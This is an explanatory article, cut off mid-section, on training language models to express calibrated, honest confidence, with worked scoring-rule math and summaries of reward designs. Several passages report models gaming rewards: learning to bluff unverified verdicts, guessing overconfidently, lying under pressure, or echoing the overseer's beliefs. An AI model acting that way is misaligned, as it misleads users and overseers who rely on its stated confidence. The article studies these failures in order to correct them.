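# Training honest uncertainty where the overseer has no ground truth

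## What is honest uncertainty, and what is missing when nobody can check the answer?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text and answers questions in ordinary language. Some of its answers are wrong, and the wrong ones tend to read as smoothly as the right ones. A partial remedy is to have the model give a probability with each answer, so that a reader knows how far to rely on it. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 model to do this on arithmetic problems, where they could compare the stated probabilities with the correct answers. But people also want to use models on questions with no answer key, such as the economic forecasts and open problems in science and mathematics that Lin and colleagues mention.

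The overseer is the person, group or weaker model that judges the answers of the model being trained and sets its reward. Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, known independently of the model being trained. A question is checkable if the overseer has the ground truth or can get it in time to use in training. Otherwise it is uncheckable.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model states, or that researchers read from it, that its answer is right. The simplest way to get this number is to have the model write it out. Researchers can also use the probability the model computes for the words of its answer, but this mixes doubt about the claim with the many ways of phrasing it. If a claim can be phrased a hundred ways, each phrasing may get a low probability even when the model is sure the claim is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022),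 a paper from the AI company Anthropic, avoids this problem by having the model first propose an answer and then give the probability that the answer is true.

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level, so that

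P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Now take a model that gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven of them right. Its confidence is 90%, its accuracy is 70%, and the gap is 20 points. To sum up such gaps over a whole test, researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

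ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

If the same model also gave ten answers at 60% and got six right, the second group would have no gap, and the ECE would be ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 points.

Ten answers are too few to show that a model is miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated model that states 90% confidence in each of ten answers will still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, by bad luck. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so no single answer can establish or refute it.

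### A calibrated model can still be useless

Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and states 70% confidence in every one. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but these confidence scores don't help a reader decide which answers to double-check.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes weather forecasts that simply repeat the historical record, such as the usual spread of temperatures in Seattle on the fourth of July. These forecasts are calibrated by construction, but they often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability over a wide range. In the paper, the forecaster's aim is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

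For a model that answers questions, the missing quality is discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation scores 1 and chance scores 0.5, which is also the score of the model that always writes "70%".

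The Brier score covers both qualities in one number. For a single answer it is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for a test is the average, and lower is better. Here are three models, each of which gets 70 of 100 answers right:

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
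| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

ECE cannot tell the second model from the third. The Brier score can.

A model that always gives the same probability can score about as well as a trained one. On one of their tests, which used multiplication and division problems, Lin and colleagues compared the trained GPT-3 with a constant probability taken from the training questions. The constant did slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.153 against GPT-3's 0.155. A low calibration error therefore means little without a constant's score on the same questions for comparison.

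### Why the Brier score favors the truth

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really holds, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Let p be the real probability that the answer is right and q the stated one. With probability p the penalty is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q², so the expected loss is

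L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

dL/dq = 2(q − p), which is zero only at q = p, where L is smallest.

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on q. It is the loss that even a perfectly candid forecaster incurs, because the world is uncertain. The term (q − p)² is the added loss from misreporting. If a model's credence is 70% and it states 90%, its average loss rises by 0.04, the difference between the first two rows of the table.

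Other plausible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and y, the expected loss would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. At p = 0.7 this equals 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. Training on such a rule would teach a model to write "100%" when it is 70% sure.

Some training methods base their rewards on the Brier score because it is strictly proper. But the argument depends on y, the ground truth. If an overseer without ground truth replaces y with its own verdict, the same algebra holds, but p becomes the probability that the overseer will approve of the answer. The best policy is then to state that probability, so the reward favors a model that reports what its overseer would believe.

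### Honesty is something else

A model is honest when what it states matches what it believes, and calibrated when the confidence it states matches how often it is right.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test a closely related distinction, using plain statements of fact instead of probabilities. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a falsehood. They then ask about the same fact in a setting where lying would be convenient, such as writing a press statement for a client. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and a belief as inaccurate if it contradicts the truth. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

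A model's stated probabilities can also be calibrated without being honest, or honest without being calibrated. For example, a model could internally assign 90% to half its answers and 50% to the other half, correctly, as in the last row of the table, but write "70%" for all of them. Its statements would be calibrated, but none would match what it believes. Lin and colleagues describe another way this could happen, in which a model imitates a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. A model that assigns 90% to its answers and writes "90%" is honest but overconfident if only 70% of those answers are right.

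Lin and colleagues nevertheless treat good calibration over a wide range of questions as evidence of honesty, because a model's strengths differ from a person's. GPT-3 did better than most people on a quiz about computer security and much worse on sums like 2 × 3 × 7, so if it had merely copied human confidence, it would soon have been miscalibrated. This is a fair inference, but someone needs the answers to establish that a model is well calibrated in the first place.

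Recent studies have found both kinds of gap. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied small open models with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model got a question right. The model's stated confidence lay along an almost perpendicular direction in the activations, and it reflected little of the usable information the model carried about its own reliability.

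Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how decisive a model's wording was with its internal confidence at each step of long written reasoning. On a set of very hard expert questions, the model QwQ-32B was right 11% of the time. Its wording scored 0.55 for decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, and three methods of estimating its internal confidence gave averages of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. The comparison with 11% is rough, because confidence in a reasoning step differs from confidence in the final answer. But a model whose wording exactly matched any of the three estimates would probably have been honest about its confidence and still far too confident. The estimates also differ by up to 0.21 on the same model and questions, so researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure what a model "believes".

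Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, uses "calibrated" to cover two requirements. Claude's uncertainty should follow evidence and sound reasoning, and Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has. Honest uncertainty worth training for requires both, because a faithful report of a badly mistaken belief does not help the reader much, and a calibrated number unconnected to the model's own beliefs may stop being calibrated as soon as the questions change.

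### Four kinds of uncheckable question

An overseer may lack the ground truth for quite different reasons, and the reason matters for what can be done about it.

Some questions can't be checked yet because their outcomes are still in the future. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of Argentina winning the 2026 football World Cup. A prediction like this can't be checked until the outcome is known, which may be too late for the model in training.

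Other questions have answers that people could find today, but finding thousands of them would take more work than anyone will do. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected 500 questions from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Some ask for the title of a science fiction story based on a few details of its plot. A person can confirm a model's proposed title only by finding the story and reading it. To reduce the work for human reviewers, Nie and colleagues had language models screen the proposed answers first. The best answering model of the time passed this screen on 15% of the questions. Nie and colleagues warn that the screens are often wrong because there is no ground truth.

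A third group of cases is beyond human competence. Chess programs play far better than any person. People can see who won a game, but they cannot tell whether the program was right to rate a position as slightly better for White. Fluri and colleagues distinguish such cases from those where the truth is merely expensive to obtain, because hiring more experts would not help in these cases.

Finally, some questions have no fact that settles them. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of judging whether one sentence implies another, where careful readers may disagree because the sentence can be read two ways. The paper also cites skin lesions that dermatologists classify differently. This example is less clear, because a biopsy can often settle what a lesion is, and in those cases an answer exists but takes more work to find.

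When a question has no factual answer, it is unclear what "70% likely to be right" means. Tao and colleagues propose reading it as the probability that a randomly chosen expert would give this answer. The usual practice is to treat the experts' majority answer as the truth. They tested this on an artificial dataset with one group of ambiguous cases, on which experts split 70 to 30. A standard correction for overconfidence lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority label, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the full range of expert opinion. The correction had made the model more confident in the majority view than the experts were.

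### A thousand answers at 70%

Suppose a model answers 1,000 unsolved questions and gives each answer a 70% probability of being true. If 700 of the answers are true, the model is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.21. If only 300 are true, it is overconfident by 40 points and its Brier score is 0.37. The overseer sees the same questions, answers and probabilities in both cases. Asking the model again or examining its activations produces more data but does not show which case is real, because the model is identical in both and the cases differ only in which answers are true, which nobody can check.

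*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Suppose the overseer has a model, complete knowledge of one kind of question and its answers, and complete knowledge of what a second kind of question looks like, but not its answers. For an arbitrary model, the overseer can work out the accuracy on the second kind only by assuming enough about how the two kinds differ to determine the probabilities of the correct answers themselves. Finding out how accurate a model is on the second kind is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor for it. The result applies directly to the example of the 1,000 questions, because every answer there has the same 70% confidence and the calibration gap is the distance between the accuracy and 70%.

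The overseer also cannot tell from the data which assumption to make. Garg and colleagues show this with two common assumptions. One is that only the mix of questions has changed, while each possible answer to a given question is as likely to be right as before. The other is that the mix of right answers has changed, while the questions that go with each answer look the same as before. Both assumptions can fit the same observations exactly, yet they imply different error rates.

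An overseer who assumes something about how the data has changed can estimate calibration error on new data without knowing the answers. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the proportions of the classes change but the examples within each class look the same. It reweights the old, labeled examples to match the new proportions. The estimate has no guarantee if that assumption is false.

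The difficulty is less severe for questions that are expensive to resolve but within human competence. An overseer who pays to resolve 50 of the 1,000, chosen at random, should find about 35 true answers in the good world and about 15 in the bad one, and chance will almost never hide that difference. The choice has to be random because the questions people manage to resolve are usually the easier ones, and a model may well be calibrated on those but not on the rest. Nobody can run this check on questions beyond human competence.

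Any substitute for an answer key therefore has to bring in an assumption that rules out the world with 300 true answers. Researchers have proposed these:

- Score the model on forecasts once the events have happened, and assume that the skill extends to questions that never resolve.
- Penalize probabilities that cannot all be right, such as a higher chance of Argentina winning the World Cup than of its surviving the group stage.
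- Put the same question to the model many times, and treat the share of matching answers as the probability that the answer is right.
- Correct the model against a second one, as Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, do with a weaker model that they assume to be better calibrated.
- Look inside the model for a signal that separates true statements from false ones, and use that in place of the stated number.
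- Have two models argue opposite sides of the question, and take the probability that a judge assigns after hearing them.
- Train calibration on checkable questions and rely on it to carry over to the others, although *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* already reported that models trained to predict whether they know an answer were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

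## How is calibration trained when the answers are known?

Modern work on this question starts with Lin and colleagues, whose version of GPT-3 was the first language model reported to express calibrated confidence about its own answers in words. GPT-3 was poorly calibrated at first, so they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples in which the confidence attached to each answer matched how often GPT-3 had been right on arithmetic problems of that type. The confidence could be a percentage or a phrase such as "high confidence".

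Calibration training only works if the model has some information about its own reliability. Lin and colleagues projected GPT-3's internal representations of questions and answers, from before fine-tuning, onto two dimensions. Right and wrong answers fell into reasonably separate regions. They took this as tentative evidence that fine-tuning taught the model to report uncertainty it already represented.

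Developers now use reinforcement learning to train most models that reason through hard problems. The model makes several attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a reward, and training makes the high-reward attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This correctness-only training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Why a correctness-only reward favors guessing

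Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and has a 10% chance of getting a question right. Guessing earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better however small the chance. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident error earns no less than an abstention.

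This explains the guessing, but an indifferent reward could leave confidence unchanged. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that it raises confidence. Under this reward, a policy does best when it puts all its probability on correct responses. The paper's proof specifies a single correct response, which is slightly too strong, because any mixture of correct responses earns just as much. But the reward doesn't discourage concentrating on one response, and a model that has become nearly certain on its training problems will tend to be nearly certain on similar problems that it gets wrong. When Ma, Wen and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B this way, its average confidence, computed from the probabilities of the words it generated, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

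Whether calibration gets worse depends on the measure. Across five sets of competition mathematics problems, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Ma and colleagues' model fell from 0.31 to 0.25, because its accuracy rose from 49% to 60% and narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. But their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

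Damani and colleagues found something similar with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about short passages of text. Correctness-only training raised accuracy from 40% to 63% and lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. But the trained model's Brier score was also 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores a model would get if it answered 63% of the questions correctly and wrote "100%" on every answer. The ECE improved even though the stated confidence lost what little information it had carried about which answers were correct.

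Other kinds of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also raise calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice exam questions, measuring confidence by the probability of each answer letter. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the post-trained ones, rising to 0.22 when the questions came in the usual chat format. The smallest Gemma model's ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42, while its accuracy rose by only nine points.

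Part of the overconfidence comes from who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as a message from the user, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the calibration error without retraining.

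These six comparisons do not isolate the effect of a correctness-only reward, because post-training mixes several methods. One method rewards responses that people prefer, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which the models that scored responses for this method gave higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they were correct.

### When a reward teaches bluffing

Sometimes a test can confirm one answer but not its opposite. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the example of a model judging whether a computer program is correct. If the model answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm the claim. If it answers "correct", no test can confirm that, because tests can only show that a program is wrong. A model rewarded for answering "correct" without proof is therefore also rewarded for giving that answer when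 the program has a bug the tests miss, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a bluff.

Let the bluff pay b for certain, and let a valid failing input pay r. If the model's attempts to find one succeed with probability p, an attempt earns pr on average. Training compares several responses to the same problem and strengthens those that score above their average, so it should favor honesty when

pr / b > 1.

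With r = 1 and p = 0.7, an attempt earns an average reward of 0.7. Training should favor honest attempts if the bluff earns a reward of 0.6, and the bluff if it earns 0.8.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven settings, using small models on logic puzzles, Python programs and grade-school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict in 20% of cases or fewer. Below 1, the outcome depended on timing, because attempts improve with practice. On one kind of puzzle at a ratio of 0.95, four runs moved toward bluffing and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest, as the success rate of their attempts rose from 0.77 to about 0.86. All of the control runs collapsed. In these runs, honest attempts received random rewards with the same average as at the start, so better attempts did not increase the reward.

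Increasing the reward for the honest verdict only helps up to a point. At a reward ratio of 3, both programming models found most of the bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy.

The collapsed models still contained the information needed to separate true cases from false ones. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe to the activations of one puzzle model before reinforcement learning. In the ten collapsed models trained from it, the same probe still separated the cases with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. By the definitions used earlier, these models had become dishonest while their internal information stayed accurate.

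The experiments used models of under four billion parameters, often with only one or two runs per setting. On the puzzles, the experimenters deliberately rewarded unproved claims. When they rewarded only claims with a valid proof, the puzzle models stayed at least 90% honest throughout. So the bluffing came from rewarding unverified claims, which an overseer without ground truth may be unable to avoid.

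The same arithmetic applies to a common remedy for guessing, which is to subtract a penalty λ for a wrong answer and give 0 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the model gains by answering when p is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3, when p is above 75%. Too large a penalty teaches the model to say it doesn't know when it does. Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics model was right about 70% of the time, so it should switch from answering to saying "I don't know" at a penalty of about 2.3. It kept answering at a penalty of about 3, but at about 9 it claimed ignorance on almost everything, including problems it could solve.

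Even a well-chosen penalty determines only whether the model answers. A reader who gets an answer under a penalty of 3 learns that the answer's chance of being right is supposed to be above 75%, but not whether it is 76% or 99%.

### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a probability q with each answer and subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

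R = y − (q − y)².

A right answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

To see what this reward encourages, let p be the probability that the answer is right. The first term averages p. The expected Brier score, worked out earlier, is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Therefore

E[R] = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is smallest when the model states q = p, and the average reward is then p². With p = 0.7, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. Because p² grows with p, a model that reports its confidence accurately earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove these two results as the two parts of a theorem.

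The second part needed proof because a calibration reward can be gamed. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and earn 0, the highest possible score. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, would average −0.21. Under RLCR, the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, but an honest answer with any chance of being right earns more on average.

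Not every proper scoring rule gives this protection. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also strictly proper. In its place the reward would be

R = y + y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q).

A surely wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns, on average,

0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31.

So the model scores higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. The same is true whenever its honest answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness would shrink the problem but not remove it. The log loss has no upper bound, so for any fixed bonus, an honest answer with a small enough chance of being right still scores lower than one that is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues show that bounded proper scoring rules avoid this problem as long as the correctness term has enough weight.

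The theorem describes the policy with the highest reward, but training may not reach it. The formula gives the weakest incentive to improve on the hardest problems, which could reduce accuracy there. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to p², while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A correctness-only reward would rise by 0.10 in both cases.

The value of y can also come from an event that happens later, such as one in the news.

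### Results on the training tasks

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the evidence was often incomplete. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. They repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. The table shows results on new questions of the same kinds. The classifier row uses a second model, trained on labeled answers to predict when the correctness-only model is right.

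| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Mathematics accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Correctness-only plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

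Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics, while accuracy fell by less than one point. But a model that was right 62.1% of the time and gave "62%" as its confidence in every answer would have an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of 0.235, only a little worse than RLCR's 0.21. Most of the drop in ECE could therefore come from learning a sensible average confidence, though the AUROC of 0.69 shows that RLCR's model can also tell right answers from wrong ones moderately well.

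On mathematics, the separate classifier was better than RLCR at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Damani and colleagues closed this gap by first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. RLCR then reached an AUROC of 0.78 and a Brier score of 0.14. Its practical advantage on familiar questions is that the same model gives the answer and the confidence estimate, so no separate classifier is needed.

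The gains come mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. Including the analysis made responses more than twice as long.

### Later designs

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLCR barely reduced accuracy, but Ma and colleagues found a larger drop on harder problems. On the 2024 exam of a difficult American mathematics competition, the model trained with RLCR got 32.8% right, compared with 40.0% for the model trained only for correctness. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between two updates. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so an update that makes right answers more likely also raises confidence. If the model is already overconfident,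 calibration requires an update in the opposite direction.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), trains accuracy and confidence separately. The reward for correctness changes only how the model generates its reasoning and answer, and a second reward changes only how it generates the confidence that follows. The confidence target combines whether this answer was right with the share of all sampled answers to the problem that were right, which varies less from sample to sample. Averaged over five mathematics tests, DCPO got 60.8% right with an ECE of 0.13. When they removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE doubled to 0.26.

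The theory behind DCPO assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but its reward for confidence is based on the absolute difference between the stated number and the target. If 70% of the sampled answers are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that cannot tell which answers are right would minimize the average absolute difference by stating 85% confidence, whereas it would minimize the average squared difference by stating 70%, its actual accuracy. DCPO still achieves good calibration results, but its reward does not guarantee them.

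*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons, because it has different information at each point. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, 75% is a good estimate before it begins. Once it has written a solution, it may have reason to think that particular solution is right or wrong. CALIBER therefore trains the first estimate toward the share of attempts that succeed and the second toward whether this answer was right, using squared error for both.

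When the two were first trained together, the early estimates collapsed to a few values, because their reward varied little among attempts at the same problem and the other rewards outweighed it. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training the early estimate alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in their 7-billion-parameter model, and for 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter one. On mathematics, the smaller model's late confidence had an ECE of 0.028, against 0.092 for RLCR, and also the best AUROC. In the larger model, the late confidence had an ECE of 0.022, against 0.029 for RLCR, but RLCR was slightly better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

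It is less clear that matching each number to its own target produced the gain. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, the smaller model's ECE on mathematics was 0.024, slightly better than with the matched design, but the larger model's worsened from 0.022 to 0.087. They also chose which stage of each model to report by its calibration on the same test questions, which probably makes all the methods look somewhat better calibrated than they are.

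Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask for a different second number, the model's confidence that its reasoning is sound. Call this c and the confidence in the answer q, as before. RL-ARC subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

- α(q − c)² if the answer is right, which discourages high confidence in an answer with doubtful reasoning behind it
- βc² if the answer is wrong, which discourages confidence in reasoning that led to an error.

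The weights α and β set the strength of each penalty. The reasoning is not labeled as sound or unsound, so c is the model's own report.

This penalty has a side effect on honesty. If both weights are 1 and the model picks the best c for each q, the expected reward becomes

p² − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)q².

The expected reward is largest when the model states a confidence of q = p / (1 + p(1 − p)), which is 58% when the true probability p is 70%. This gives the model an incentive to understate its confidence, though by less if the weights are smaller. Lowering the stated confidence of a model that tends to be overconfident can improve calibration on average, but this reward lacks RLCR's guarantee that the true probability is the best one to state.

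The table compares the designs with correctness-only training and RLCR, listing accuracy first and ECE second. All the tests are in mathematics but differ in difficulty, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study and model | Correctness-only | RLCR | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 | DCPO: 60.8%, 0.13 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B model | 78.9%, 0.21 | 78.6%, 0.09 | CALIBER: 78.0%, 0.03 |
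| Finlay and colleagues, 30B model | 83.3%, 0.16 | 82.6%, 0.03 | CALIBER: 81.7%, 0.02 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | RL-ARC: 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | RL-ARC: 56.7%, 0.25 |

In every row, ECE drops most between correctness-only training and RLCR, although for the Llama model the drop is modest and accuracy falls by seven points. The later designs mostly recover accuracy or improve calibration further. When the answers are known, calibration on familiar questions is largely tractable, but calibration error on other kinds of question remains considerably higher.

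### How often deployed models guess

Leading commercial models still guess often. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, attributes this partly to benchmarks that count right answers without penalizing wrong ones, which encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. Its AA-Omniscience test asks difficult factual questions and allows models to decline. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

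The newest rates, for two OpenAI models, come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Published | Guesses when it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
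| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the questions in October, so older rates are not directly comparable.

The differences show that capable models need not guess often. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the firm's overall index when it came out, and its rate was less than a quarter of Claude Opus 5.5's. The comparison does not show which training methods caused the differences.

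The rate also has to be read together with accuracy. A model that answers 65 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest gives about 21 wrong answers and declines 14 times, so about three-quarters of its answers are right. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from shortly before GPT-6.2's release. A small model can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it would get wrong, even if it can answer very few correctly. The test records only whether a model answers, so it cannot show whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

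## Can future events supply the missing answers?

An overseer can ask a model for the probability that a candidate will win an upcoming election, store it, and compute the Brier score once the votes are in. This approach, called delayed resolution, lets the overseer score forecasts on questions that nobody, including the best experts, can answer when the forecast is made.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes avoids the problem described earlier, in which a model scored against its overseer's verdict does best by stating what the overseer would believe. Someone still has to read the result, but recognizing who won an election is much easier than predicting the winner. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with training in which a second model judges the answers. The second model works from the information the first already had, and its biases pass into the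 reward. An outcome adds information that did not exist when the model made its forecast.

The obvious drawback is the wait, since reinforcement learning needs thousands of scored attempts and a question about next year's election can't be scored until next year. Researchers get around this by using events that have already happened. A language model learns from text collected up to a cutoff date, so researchers can ask it to forecast a later event, look up the outcome and compute the reward at once. Testing a forecaster on past events is called backtesting. It works only if no information from after the forecast date reaches the model, and much of the work in these studies goes into preventing such leaks.

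### Turning old news into questions

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, built a forecaster called OpenForecaster from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Prediction websites have too few questions for training at scale, and most of those are yes-or-no questions, where bad reasoning still has an even chance of a reward. So the researchers produced their own questions from the news:

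1. They collected 248,321 English-language articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025.
2. A language model wrote three questions about each article, 744,963 in all. Each came with some background, a resolution date and a short answer copied from the article.
3. A second model threw out 60% of the questions, usually because the article did not settle the answer clearly, and kept the best remaining question from each article. That left 157,260.
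4. The second model then rewrote passages that gave the answer away, and a text search caught what it missed. More than 40% of the selected questions had contained their own answer.
5. The researchers dropped questions with numerical answers and those that resolved before 2024, which left 52,183.

A sample question, which the same process produced from a later article, asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. (The answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.)

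Step 4 was essential. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. The same amount of training improved its forecasting once the leaked answers were removed.

For each question, the model also receives up to five relevant news passages, retrieved from an archive of a million articles and all published at least a month before the question resolves. These passages raised accuracy by 9 to 18% across the models that Chandak and colleagues tried. The archive consists of fixed monthly snapshots, so it excludes later edits to articles.

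The training questions separate past from future less reliably than the test questions do. Qwen3's developers have not published its training cutoff. When prompted for it, the model usually outputs October 2023 or June 2024, while the training questions start in January 2024. Its pretraining data may therefore include some of the outcomes it was supposed to predict, and in those cases the reward would teach it to rely on recall. The test does not have this problem because all its questions resolve after April 2025, when the developers released the model.

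### Why the model answered "Unknown"

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. With y = 1 for a right answer, y = 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated probability, they were:

- accuracy alone, y
- a Brier-type reward, y − (q − y)², which is the same as the RLCR reward in the previous section
- the two added together, 2y − (q − y)².

Training for accuracy alone ruined calibration, as it does in mathematics. The resulting model scored below zero on the Brier-type measure, so it would have scored higher by assigning 0% confidence to every answer.

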